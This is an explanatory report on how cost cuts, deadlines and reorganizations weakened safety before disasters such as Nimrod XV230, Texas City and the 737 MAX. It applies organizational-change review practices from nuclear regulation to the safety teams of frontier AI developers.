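# Reorganization and growth pressure at frontier AI developers: what organizational accidents can teach

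## What is an organizational accident, and what is a frontier AI developer?

An organizational accident is an accident whose causes include decisions about structure, money, staffing or schedule that people made far from the scene, often years earlier. The idea comes from research on nuclear plants, aircraft, oil platforms and spacecraft, but some researchers now apply it to AI companies. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies face the same organizational dynamics that preceded several technological disasters, however capable their models become. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety of an AI system depends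 on the whole organization around it, and that testing the model alone cannot show that the system is safe.

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from three people: James Reason, Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan.

### Latent conditions

Reason, a British psychologist, introduced the term "organizational accident" in a 1997 book. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, quotes his definition of these accidents as rare but often catastrophic events in complex technologies, with many causes that involve people at different levels of a company. Reason contrasted them with individual accidents, such as a fall from a ladder, in which the person who makes the mistake is often the one who gets hurt. An organizational accident can kill people who had no part in the work. A good record on individual accidents is poor evidence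 about the risk of organizational accidents. SINTEF notes that the Longford gas plant in Australia had excellent injury statistics for years before an explosion killed two workers there in 1998.

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) explained how such accidents happen. Hazardous technologies have several layers of defence. Some are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns; others depend on people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, and Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice rarely matters, but harm follows when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

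The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects usually pass quickly. Latent conditions are weaknesses that result from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They do no visible harm until other failures combine with them. Reason stressed that even a sensible decision can create one. Some latent conditions, such as time pressure, understaffing or inexperience, provoke errors in the workplace. Others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave a lasting gap in a defence. Either kind can lie dormant for years. Reason thought the specific form of an active failure was hard to foresee, but argued that an organization can find and repair latent conditions before an accident.

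Kroll and colleagues say safety science has moved beyond older ideas such as the Swiss cheese model, because they read it as assuming that failure is random. They add that accidents can happen even when every component works to specification. The criticism about randomness applies more to the famous picture of the model than to Reason's article, in which he traces many of the holes to management decisions. Still, the article does not fully explain why holes in separate layers would grow at the same time. Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, had offered an explanation three years earlier.

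### Drift toward a boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. The company fails financially if work crosses the first edge, the workload becomes more than staff will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs within this space, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen likened to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers push for lower cost, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work toward the safety edge, although nobody has chosen to make it less safe.

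Layered defences help to hide the movement. If a plant has several safeguards, neglecting one has no immediate visible effect, because the others still hold. The safe limit for one department therefore depends on which safeguards other departments have neglected, and no single decision maker can see the state of all of them. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. He read the court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrügge ferry as evidence of this migration, not of a coincidence of independent errors. On this view, if the mistake that set off an accident had been prevented, another would probably have set it off later.

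Safety campaigns can push back, but only while someone keeps up the pressure. Rasmussen thought it more promising to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people who work near it and let them practise coping with it.

The model is a diagram without units, so it can't be used directly to measure how close a company is to the edge. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later study, turned it into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to produce drift in principle, but it doesn't show whether a given company is drifting.

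### Normalization of deviance

Pressure alone does not explain how competent people come to believe that each step is safe. Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied this problem through the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, which usually means that people gradually accept a departure from a safety rule because nothing bad has yet come of it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it similarly, as deviations from norms becoming ingrained through production pressures, poor communication and workplace culture. Production pressure is the push to deliver more, sooner or more cheaply, which competes with safety work for time, staff and money.

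In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls discovering, thirteen months into her project, that the supposed violations she was examining had complied with NASA's rules. She had started from the official account that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. The presidential commission, for example, thought that a "waiver" of a launch constraint meant ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that staff issued after an extra review and an engineering risk assessment.

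The standard itself had loosened over the years as engineers accepted more and more damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. After a flight, they would find unexpected damage, treat it as a possible sign of danger, analyze it, and then reclassify it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical limit, and the next successful flight made that limit a precedent.

Vaughan gives three reasons why the cycle continued. First, through repeated decisions, the engineers and managers built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Second, budget cuts and an accelerated launch schedule had made compromise between cost, schedule and safety an ordinary part of the job for engineers as much as for managers. Third, detail was lost as information moved up the hierarchy. The lowest review involved day-long arguments over thick packages of charts, but by the top review the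 material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this loss of information structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

Vaughan used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, along with interviews and hearing transcripts, to reconstruct decisions about one component between 1977 and 1985. Her detailed study of one component can show how normalization works, but not how often it happens or how often it ends in disaster. If she is right, though, an organization in serious trouble could pass an audit that checks only whether staff followed the procedure.

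A hypothetical fuel depot shows how the three accounts differ. An alarm, an automatic shutoff valve and an hourly inspection on foot keep its largest tank from overflowing. Head office reasonably merges two maintenance crews to save money, but afterward testing the valve is no longer anyone's job. The valve seizes up without anyone noticing, which is what Reason calls a latent condition. As deliveries increase, the night shift inspects the tank every two hours and later every three, since each change saves effort and no fuel ever spills. This is Rasmussen's drift, and it would have happened without the merger. Then the alarm begins to sound late, when the tank is 93 percent full instead of 90. Engineers investigate, note that nothing overflowed and record 93 percent as acceptable. A year later, they cite that decision as precedent and accept 96. Vaughan's account is about this step, in which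 people follow the correct procedure and still approve a growing deviation. One night a delivery runs a few minutes too long, and none of the three safeguards stops the tank from overflowing.

### Inside a frontier AI developer

Engineers train an AI model on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behavior line by line, and people discover much of what it can do only by testing it. This shapes how the companies divide their work.

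Research teams design and train the models, and product teams turn them into chatbots, coding tools and services that customers pay for. Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, and to detect when the models do not. Before a release, testing teams check whether the new model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is called red-teaming. Security staff protect the models from theft and guard the company's systems. Policy staff write the rules for customers and deal with governments. The boundaries between these groups vary by company, and outsiders often use "safety team" for both the safety researchers and the testers.

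Barkett and colleagues point out that safety teams, product teams and company leaders have different incentives and see different information. They warn that a developer may document a red team's findings without giving the team any authority to change the outcome.

Developers make part of this work public in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. It typically defines a threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before releasing a model that crosses it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A system card, also called a model card, is a report published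 alongside a model, describing its safety tests and their results.

Senior executives usually make the final decision on a release, based on evidence and advice from testers and safety staff. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Barkett and colleagues object to the general arrangement in which companies define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to constrain their own releases. The executives who weigh a safety warning are also responsible for revenue and the launch date. They may still decide well, but they have to judge safety while under production pressure.

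### Compute

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialized chips in large data centers, and nearly every team needs it. Researchers use it to train the next model, product teams to serve customers, safety researchers to run experiments, and testers to run thousands of trials on a model. New data centers take a long time to build, so in any given month a company's leaders divide a roughly fixed supply. Customers pay for the compute they use, but safety experiments bring in no revenue directly, so their share is at risk of being cut when supply is short.

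*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the same filing, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals evidently count different things, but by either figure Anthropic will need a great deal of future revenue to meet its obligations.

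### Who owns the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial arm. The foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing but had not yet decided when to list (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

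Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the structure in the company's filing, the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

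Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Meta, also publicly traded, develops its models in-house. The company that makes the Grok models, founded by Elon Musk as xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba is publicly traded, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit pledge comes when the public benefit becomes costly. In the kind of accident Reason described, neglecting safety may cause no visible harm for years. Merging two research divisions, losing half a testing team or moving a launch date up by two weeks harms nobody on the day it happens. The question is whether such changes in structure, staffing and schedule weaken safety work at AI developers before anyone can see harm.

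## How did cost cuts, deadlines and reorganizations weaken safety before past disasters?

Investigators have documented in detail how business decisions affected safety before the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006, a refinery explosion in Texas in 2005 and two airliner crashes in 2018 and 2019. Their reports provide strong evidence of what the organizations decided and which safeguards weakened afterward, but less conclusive evidence about whether different decisions would have prevented the deaths.

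### Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 service personnel aboard died (UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). An RAF inquiry concluded that fuel had leaked onto a hot air pipe shortly after the aircraft refueled in flight, according to The Independent's *MoD cost-cutting blamed for Nimrod deaths*.

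Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, then led a wider review. Its chapter on organizational causes, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), begins with a 1998 government defence review that led the Ministry of Defence to merge the logistics services of the army, navy and air force into one organization in April 2000. Its first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, committed the organization's 43,000 staff to cutting the cost of their work by 20 percent in about five years. This came on top of a 3 percent budget cut over three years and an assumed efficiency saving of 3 percent a year for four years. By mid-2002, the organization had launched more than 900 cost-reduction initiatives.

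Over the same period, the ministry dismantled parts of the system that kept its aircraft airworthy. It abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, let full airworthiness audits lapse and removed a senior tier of supervision. About 100 project teams gained wide freedom to manage their own aircraft and equipment. Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the tier above him was removed.

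Between 2001 and 2005, the Nimrod team was responsible for producing a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to operate. The risks that later destroyed XV230 were already present in the aircraft, but the safety case failed to capture them. Haddon-Cave held individuals responsible, including Baber, but also found that Baber and a colleague had been preoccupied with savings and reorganization and so gave the safety case too little attention.

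Haddon-Cave called these organizational pressures and failures "a significant causal factor" in the loss. The evidence for distraction is good because it includes testimony from the people under pressure, but it can't show that a less distracted team would have found the fault. Pressure also rose because the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased demand for aircraft that were already about 30 years old, and delays to their replacement kept them in service longer than planned.

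Cowan disputed much of this account. He told the review that 20 percent was an "aspirational target", which could have been 15 or 25 percent. He said that creating the organization had not directly caused any budget or staff cuts, and that managers would assess the risks of each measure separately. Haddon-Cave replied that the target was an order, and criticized Cowan for launching it without assessing its overall effect on safety.

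The ministry contested little, and in its first response, published by WiredGov, it accepted that the issues stretched more widely across Defence. *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009 (Haddon-Cave, 2009), reports that the ministry later accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new authority to oversee military airworthiness.

### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. it showed about eight feet of liquid, when the true level was 158 feet. The liquid then overflowed and shot out of an old vent stack, forming a vapor cloud that exploded at 1:20 p.m. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured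 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the vent system.

Amoco, which owned the refinery until merging with BP in 1999, had a large central safety organization. It included a group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases rather than everyday injuries such as falls. That group reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP dismantled the central organization, handed most of its duties to individual businesses and replaced part of it with voluntary committees. This saved money, but process safety staff no longer reported to the senior executives in charge of refining.

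BP's chief executive told business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent from their 1998 level by 2001. At the Texas City refinery, fixed costs fell by 23 percent in the first year. The head of another BP refinery considered the target unsafe because it followed years of cuts, and refused to meet it in full.

Many of those earlier cuts were Amoco's. The Chemical Safety Board drew on BP's own documents for these figures:

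| Item at Texas City | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 1992–2000 | Down 84% |
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | Down 52% |
| Maintenance spending | 1992–1999 | Down 41% |
| Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance | 1998–1999 | Down 45% |
| Training budget (including neighboring BP plants) | 1998–2004 | $2.8 million to $1.4 million |
| Training staff (including neighboring BP plants) | 1998–2004 | 28 to 8 |

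The cuts reduced staffing in the control room. In 1999, managers combined the control-room jobs for two units, and in 2001 they added a third unit. BP estimated that running all three in steady conditions took one operator about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. A startup requires much more manual control, and internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 both called for a second operator during startups, but the refinery provided a second operator only for certain steps. On the day of the explosion, a single operator handled the three units and the startup, after working 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

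That operator had never received training on the danger of overfilling a tower. The refinery had moved much of its teaching from classrooms to computers, which the head of training called a business decision to minimize costs. The training department had asked for simulators since 2000 so that operators could practice emergencies, but managers did not buy them. The head of training later said cost was the main obstacle.

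Deadlines also weakened safety. Managers knew before the startup that a pressure valve, the level gauge and a sight glass for checking the level by eye were faulty, but they went ahead because the maintenance schedule left no time for repairs. A year earlier, staff on another unit had likewise found a thinning pipe near the end of a shutdown and left it unrepaired. The pipe failed after the restart and caused a fire that did $30 million in damage. BP's own investigators found that people had felt intimidated into meeting the schedule and budget.

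The vent stack was a much older problem. It released vapor directly into the air, while a safer design would have sent the vapor to a flare to be burned. Amoco replaced the equipment in 1997 with the same kind. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

Executives had plenty of warning about the Texas City refinery. In August 2002, an internal study reported serious concerns about a possible major accident there. That October, a senior executive in London told refinery leaders that the refining business was in "crisis mode" financially and that they had to curb spending. Later that month, a follow-up analysis linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. In 2004, three major accidents at the refinery killed three workers. Late that year, executives asked for another 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's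 leader won back less than half of it.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP caused the disaster, and that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure had impaired process safety. The board followed the example of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, interviewing 370 people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. Its members approved the report 5–0 (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

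BP agreed that the accident was preventable but questioned the basis for some of the board's comments (Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). It disputed that budget cuts had hurt safety at Texas City. A company spokesperson said BP's own investigation had not identified funding and budget decisions as root causes (EHS Today's *CSB*). When the final report came out, BP said it disagreed with parts of it but did not elaborate.

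In BP's favor, maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, and an industry comparison showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar ones. The Chemical Safety Board answered that much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to whether the refinery was becoming safer. The evidence that cost cuts weakened safety is stronger for staffing and training, where the documents connect a particular saving to a safeguard that was missing on the day of the accident.

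A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined safety culture and management at all five of BP's US refineries. It found significant process safety problems at every one and concluded that BP's structure had produced "a number of weak process safety voices". Its remit excluded the root causes of the explosion. The panel's findings support the board's picture of BP, but they also show that a refinery could have the same company-wide weaknesses without suffering a disaster on this scale.

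### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a sensor, and the pilots could not overcome it.

Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition with Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its main rival to the 737. Boeing could have designed a new aircraft, but in 2011 it chose to modify the 737, which was faster and cheaper. Regulators could then certify the plane as a variant of an existing model, which would spare airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. The House of Representatives' transportation committee, which reported on the crashes in September 2020, found that Boeing had a direct financial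 stake in avoiding this training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required it.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, engineers gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Someone assessed each change and judged it acceptable. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's successful record on a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

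The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, should have been an independent check, but it had long delegated much of its certification work to employees paid by Boeing. The House committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees in this role perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on safety concerns. It named production pressure as a main theme of its investigation and attributed the crashes to mistaken engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

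The committee's Democratic majority prepared the report, which is less conclusive about commercial pressure than about the technical failure. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash alone, including a miscalibrated sensor. Boeing acknowledged making mistakes, and in a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The settlement also stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. This explanation is much narrower than the committee's, although prosecutors were deciding whom to charge with fraud, not trying to explain the whole design process.

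Congress also ordered the FAA to convene an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel's February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. It also found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against employees who did certification work for the FAA, but supervisors could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. The report is evidence of how long such problems can last, but not of what caused the crashes, which the panel did not investigate.

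### Shared mechanisms

Four mechanisms recur in these cases, though the evidence for them is uneven.

It became unclear who was responsible for some duties. On the morning of the Texas City explosion, the unit's supervisor left for a family emergency, and it was unclear who was in charge afterward. Nobody did the required pre-startup safety review, which would have cleared unnecessary people from the area. The refinery's process safety group had changed departments twice in about four years, and BP assessed the effects on safety only informally. At the Ministry of Defence, responsibility passed down to project teams while the levels that used to check their work disappeared. For the 737 MAX, duties were divided more clearly on paper, but the FAA relied on work by Boeing employees that it was supposed to verify.

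Experienced people also became scarce, or moved on too quickly to see the results of their decisions. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the explosion. Consultants who surveyed the refinery weeks beforehand said they had never seen leadership change so often in such a short time. They found that managers thought it more acceptable to delay spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". At the ministry, ambitious officers on two-year postings saw meeting savings targets as the way to promotion. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, told Haddon-Cave that he had not been fully qualified for the job and had "no idea" whether the targets were achievable. Barkett and colleagues do not trace the 737 MAX crashes to a loss of expertise, so the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from the other two cases.

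The burden of proof shifted onto people who urged caution. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned that too few people were trying to keep up historical levels of flying, and that this threatened safety. Officials dismissed the warning as emotive and lacking substantive evidence. At Texas City, the refinery's leader had to argue for money to keep existing equipment safe, even after the deaths in 2004. Barkett and colleagues describe the same shift at NASA, which had once required proof that a flight was safe but by the 1986 Challenger launch required its engineers to prove that it was unsafe. Managers also overrule many warnings that no accident follows, so a rejected warning is weak evidence by itself that safety is weakening. A change in who has to prove the case is stronger evidence, because it affects every later warning.

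Finally, good results on the wrong measures hid the decline in safety. In the Texas City bonus plan, cost measures counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excluded deaths. The refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever in 2004, but leaks and other releases had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2003, managers also stopped counting completed process safety tasks toward bonuses, and the share of tasks completed fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

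BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The Baker Panel said, in a statement quoted by CBS News, that BP had wrongly taken lower injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The ministry's performance reports to Parliament similarly tracked the logistics organization's progress toward its savings target, which did not show whether its aircraft were safe. Boeing's tanker did have a good record, but with a different version of the system.

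On March 15, 2005, the Texas City refinery's safety department warned in its annual plan that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

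## How do high-hazard industries check a reorganization before it happens?

Some regulators now expect a formal review rather than the informal assessment BP made at Texas City. Safety specialists call this review management of organizational change. Before a company changes its structure or staffing, it works out who holds each safety duty, who will hold it afterward and what could go wrong during the change.

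The idea of checking a reorganization in advance comes from engineering. A nuclear plant assesses the risks before it modifies a safety valve, and in 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a report calling for a similar approach to organizational changes.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Organisational change and major accident hazards* the same year. The guidance begins with a 1992 accident at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, where fires killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. After a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had organized the job, and they reported to an overworked manager. In HSE's experience, companies often analyzed organizational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment, partly because they understood the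 effects less well.

HSE's guidance is not compulsory, but British nuclear operators commit an offence if they breach a condition of their site licence. Condition 36 requires operators to control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety. They must classify each change by its importance to safety and document why it is safe. *LC 36*, a 2026 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the condition's current wording.

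### What triggers a review

The IAEA's *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014) includes a short screening checklist. The first question is whether a change involves a position that could affect safety, such as a reactor operator, a maintenance worker or a member of a safety committee. The next is whether the change would reduce the number of these positions or of the people in them, or significantly alter their duties. If the answer is yes, the change needs a more detailed assessment.

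Some changes that trigger a review don't look like reorganizations. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) covers the organizational effects of new technology, since even a small change to a process may require new procedures and training. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* points out that an apparently static organization also changes as its workforce ages. Replacing one qualified person with another usually needs no review, unless several such replacements happen in the same area.

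ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives examples of four categories of change. The category depends on how much harm a change could do if the company planned or executed it badly, before counting any planned safeguards.

| Category | Possible loss of nuclear safety | Examples | ONR's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | A merger; a change across several divisions; large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | Must agree before the change |
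| 2 | Significant | A large cut to a safety team; a transfer of key safety responsibilities | Receives at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on a review |
| 3 | Minor | A small cut to a team; a transfer of responsibilities between departments | Can inspect the operator's register of changes and call one in |
| 4 | Negligible or none | A cut to a team with little or no safety role | Same as category 3 |

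A company could avoid scrutiny by dividing a large change into several small ones. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and expects operators to assess related changes together. Haddon-Cave criticized the Nimrod savings target on the same principle.

The rules also apply to changes at the top of the company. One of ONR's examples of a risky change is demoting the head of safety from the board or executive team, which deprives the directors of an independent, authoritative adviser.

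### Matching duties to people

A reviewer needs a record of the current organization to tell what a change will remove. At a British nuclear site, this record is the nuclear baseline, which lists the posts, skills and numbers of people the operator needs to manage nuclear safety. According to the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, the baseline should describe a fully capable organization, with enough people to cover leave, training and sickness, and not just the minimum crew that could shut down a plant.

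The baseline also records weaknesses, such as singletons, technical skills that only one person has. A sample baseline in the forum's guide shows why head count can mislead. Its rows list nine required posts and 12 people to fill them (the printed totals, 14 and 15, do not match the rows). The surplus is all in policy and strategy. The safety manager and the senior engineers are close to retirement, another engineer has no successor, and nobody has a plan for any of these posts. ONR likewise tells its inspectors not to treat a filled post as sufficient evidence, but to confirm that the person in it can realistically do the work.

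HSE describes the next stage, mapping, as painstaking. The company identifies everyone the change will affect and lists each person's tasks, including paperwork, emergency roles and other responsibilities outside the daily routine. For each task, it records the skill and working time required. It then compares the old and new organizations to find tasks it has overlooked, people who will have too much to do, and tasks that one person may have to do at the same time. Staff need to take part because some of the knowledge and relationships that keep a site safe are not in any job description.

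Mapping covers duties one at a time, so it can miss problems that arise only when several people have to act together. HSE therefore also recommends testing the proposed organization against realistic emergencies.

### Moving from the old structure to the new one

The transition to a new structure can be dangerous even if the structure itself is sound, so HSE wants companies to assess the transition separately from the final structure. Even a plan to cut staff usually increases the workload for a time, because people have to train their successors and write new procedures. HSE advises companies to make changes in phases where possible and to complete the necessary preparations before reducing staff. If the transitional organization will differ greatly from both the old and new structures, the IAEA recommends giving it its own temporary management.

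ONR also warns that a restructuring can divert competent staff from their normal work, much as reorganization distracted the Nimrod team from its safety case. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum suggests hold points, at which the change stops until someone has checked that the previous stage worked. It also says that senior managers often want reorganizations done fast, sometimes to unrealistic deadlines, and that colleagues should challenge them. Very slow changes are also risky because they prolong stress and uncertainty.

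### Who can refuse

Under the forum's sample rules, the person who wants a reorganization cannot approve it alone. A line manager can approve a change with an insignificant effect on safety, but someone independent still checks that it was categorized correctly. A change with a major effect needs an independent assessment by a qualified person, a safety committee's endorsement, the regulator's agreement, and approval at director or board level.

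The operator's own procedures give ONR the right to agree to a change in advance, and ONR describes such rights as administrative arrangements with no formal legal basis. However, condition 36 gives ONR the legal power to order an operator to halt a change, and the operator then can't resume without ONR's consent. ONR expects to use this power rarely, so much depends on the operator's willingness to wait. Inspectors are supposed to ask whether the board would delay a program if the organization were not ready.

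### What happens afterward

The review continues after approval. HSE recommends choosing measures that would show safety weakening before an accident, such as overtime or maintenance backlogs, and starting to collect them before the change as a baseline. Because the effects may be subtle or slow, it suggests further reviews six months to a year later. The forum's guide describes using surveys and interviews to ask staff how their workload has changed and whether their new role is clear.

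Both HSE and ONR want companies to be prepared to reverse a change. For the most consequential changes, ONR suggests staying able to reverse them for a suitable period. This means not immediately dispersing the people or discarding the arrangements that the old structure relied on.

### A safety team of 30, split three ways

Management of organizational change would check an AI developer's structure roughly as a safety framework checks its models. Suppose a developer has a safety team of 30 people with ten duties, and its executives want to divide the team among the research, product and security groups without laying anyone off. A real review would list names, skills and hours, but even a simple count shows the main problems.

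| Duty | People before | People after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for help with biological weapons | 4 | 4 in security | Covered |
| Test models for hacking ability | 5 | 5 in security | Covered |
| Red-team models before release | 6 | 6 in product | Covered, but they now report to the launch manager |
| Monitor released models for misuse | 3 | 3 in product | Covered |
| Study whether models deceive their users | 4 | 4 in research | Covered |
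| Develop safer training methods | 4 | 4 in research | Covered |
| Maintain the testing software | 2 | 1 in research | Now depends on one person |
| Write the system card | 1 | 1 in product | Still depends on one person |
| Advise executives on delaying a release | 1, the team's head | Nobody | No owner |
| Respond to emergencies at night and on weekends | 6, taking turns alongside other duties | Nobody | No owner |

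All 30 people still have jobs. The team's head becomes a researcher, and one of the two software engineers moves to product features. But two duties no longer have an owner. Nobody decided to abolish the emergency rota, but it drew two people from each of the new groups, and each manager assumes another group will run it.

Two more duties each depend on one person. The split created this weakness for the testing software, but the review found that the system card already had it. The system card's author will also write product documentation in the new job. Both tasks peak in the two weeks before a launch, so the author may not have time for the system card despite being assigned to it.

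An emergency exercise reveals more. Suppose that late on a Saturday night, an automatic alert shows that a released model is helping customers break into other companies' computers. Under the old structure, the person on call would contact the hacking specialists and the team head, who would ask the executives to withdraw the model. After the split, the monitoring staff work in product and the hacking specialists in security. Nobody is on call, and no one is responsible for taking the problem to the executives.

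Under ONR's examples, the split would probably fall into category 1, because it crosses several divisions. Before approving it, reviewers would require the company to:

- name someone to advise on delaying releases, with direct access to the executives who decide;
- set up a new emergency rota and rehearse the Saturday-night scenario;
- train a second person to maintain the testing software and another to write system cards;
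- settle who can overrule the launch manager if the red team needs more time;
- record overdue tests, overtime and vacancies for several months before the move, for later comparison.

They might also set a hold point, so that the security group moves first and the others wait until the new rota has worked for a month. They would ask whether the executives could get what they want another way, perhaps by keeping the team together and lending its members to each group.

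The company could instead transfer 9 people to security in March, 11 to product in May and the remaining 10 to research in July. Reviewers might class each move as category 3, a transfer of responsibilities between departments. They might not notice the loss of the rota in any single review, because two of its six members leave each time.

### How well the reviews work

The argument for these reviews is based largely on accidents that followed changes nobody had assessed properly. Besides Texas City, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum cites the Longford gas plant, where the company had moved key expertise away from the site without adequately considering the consequences. Such cases show the harm that can follow when a review is missing, but not how often reviews prevent accidents. That is hard to measure because major accidents are rare and careful companies probably take other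 precautions too.

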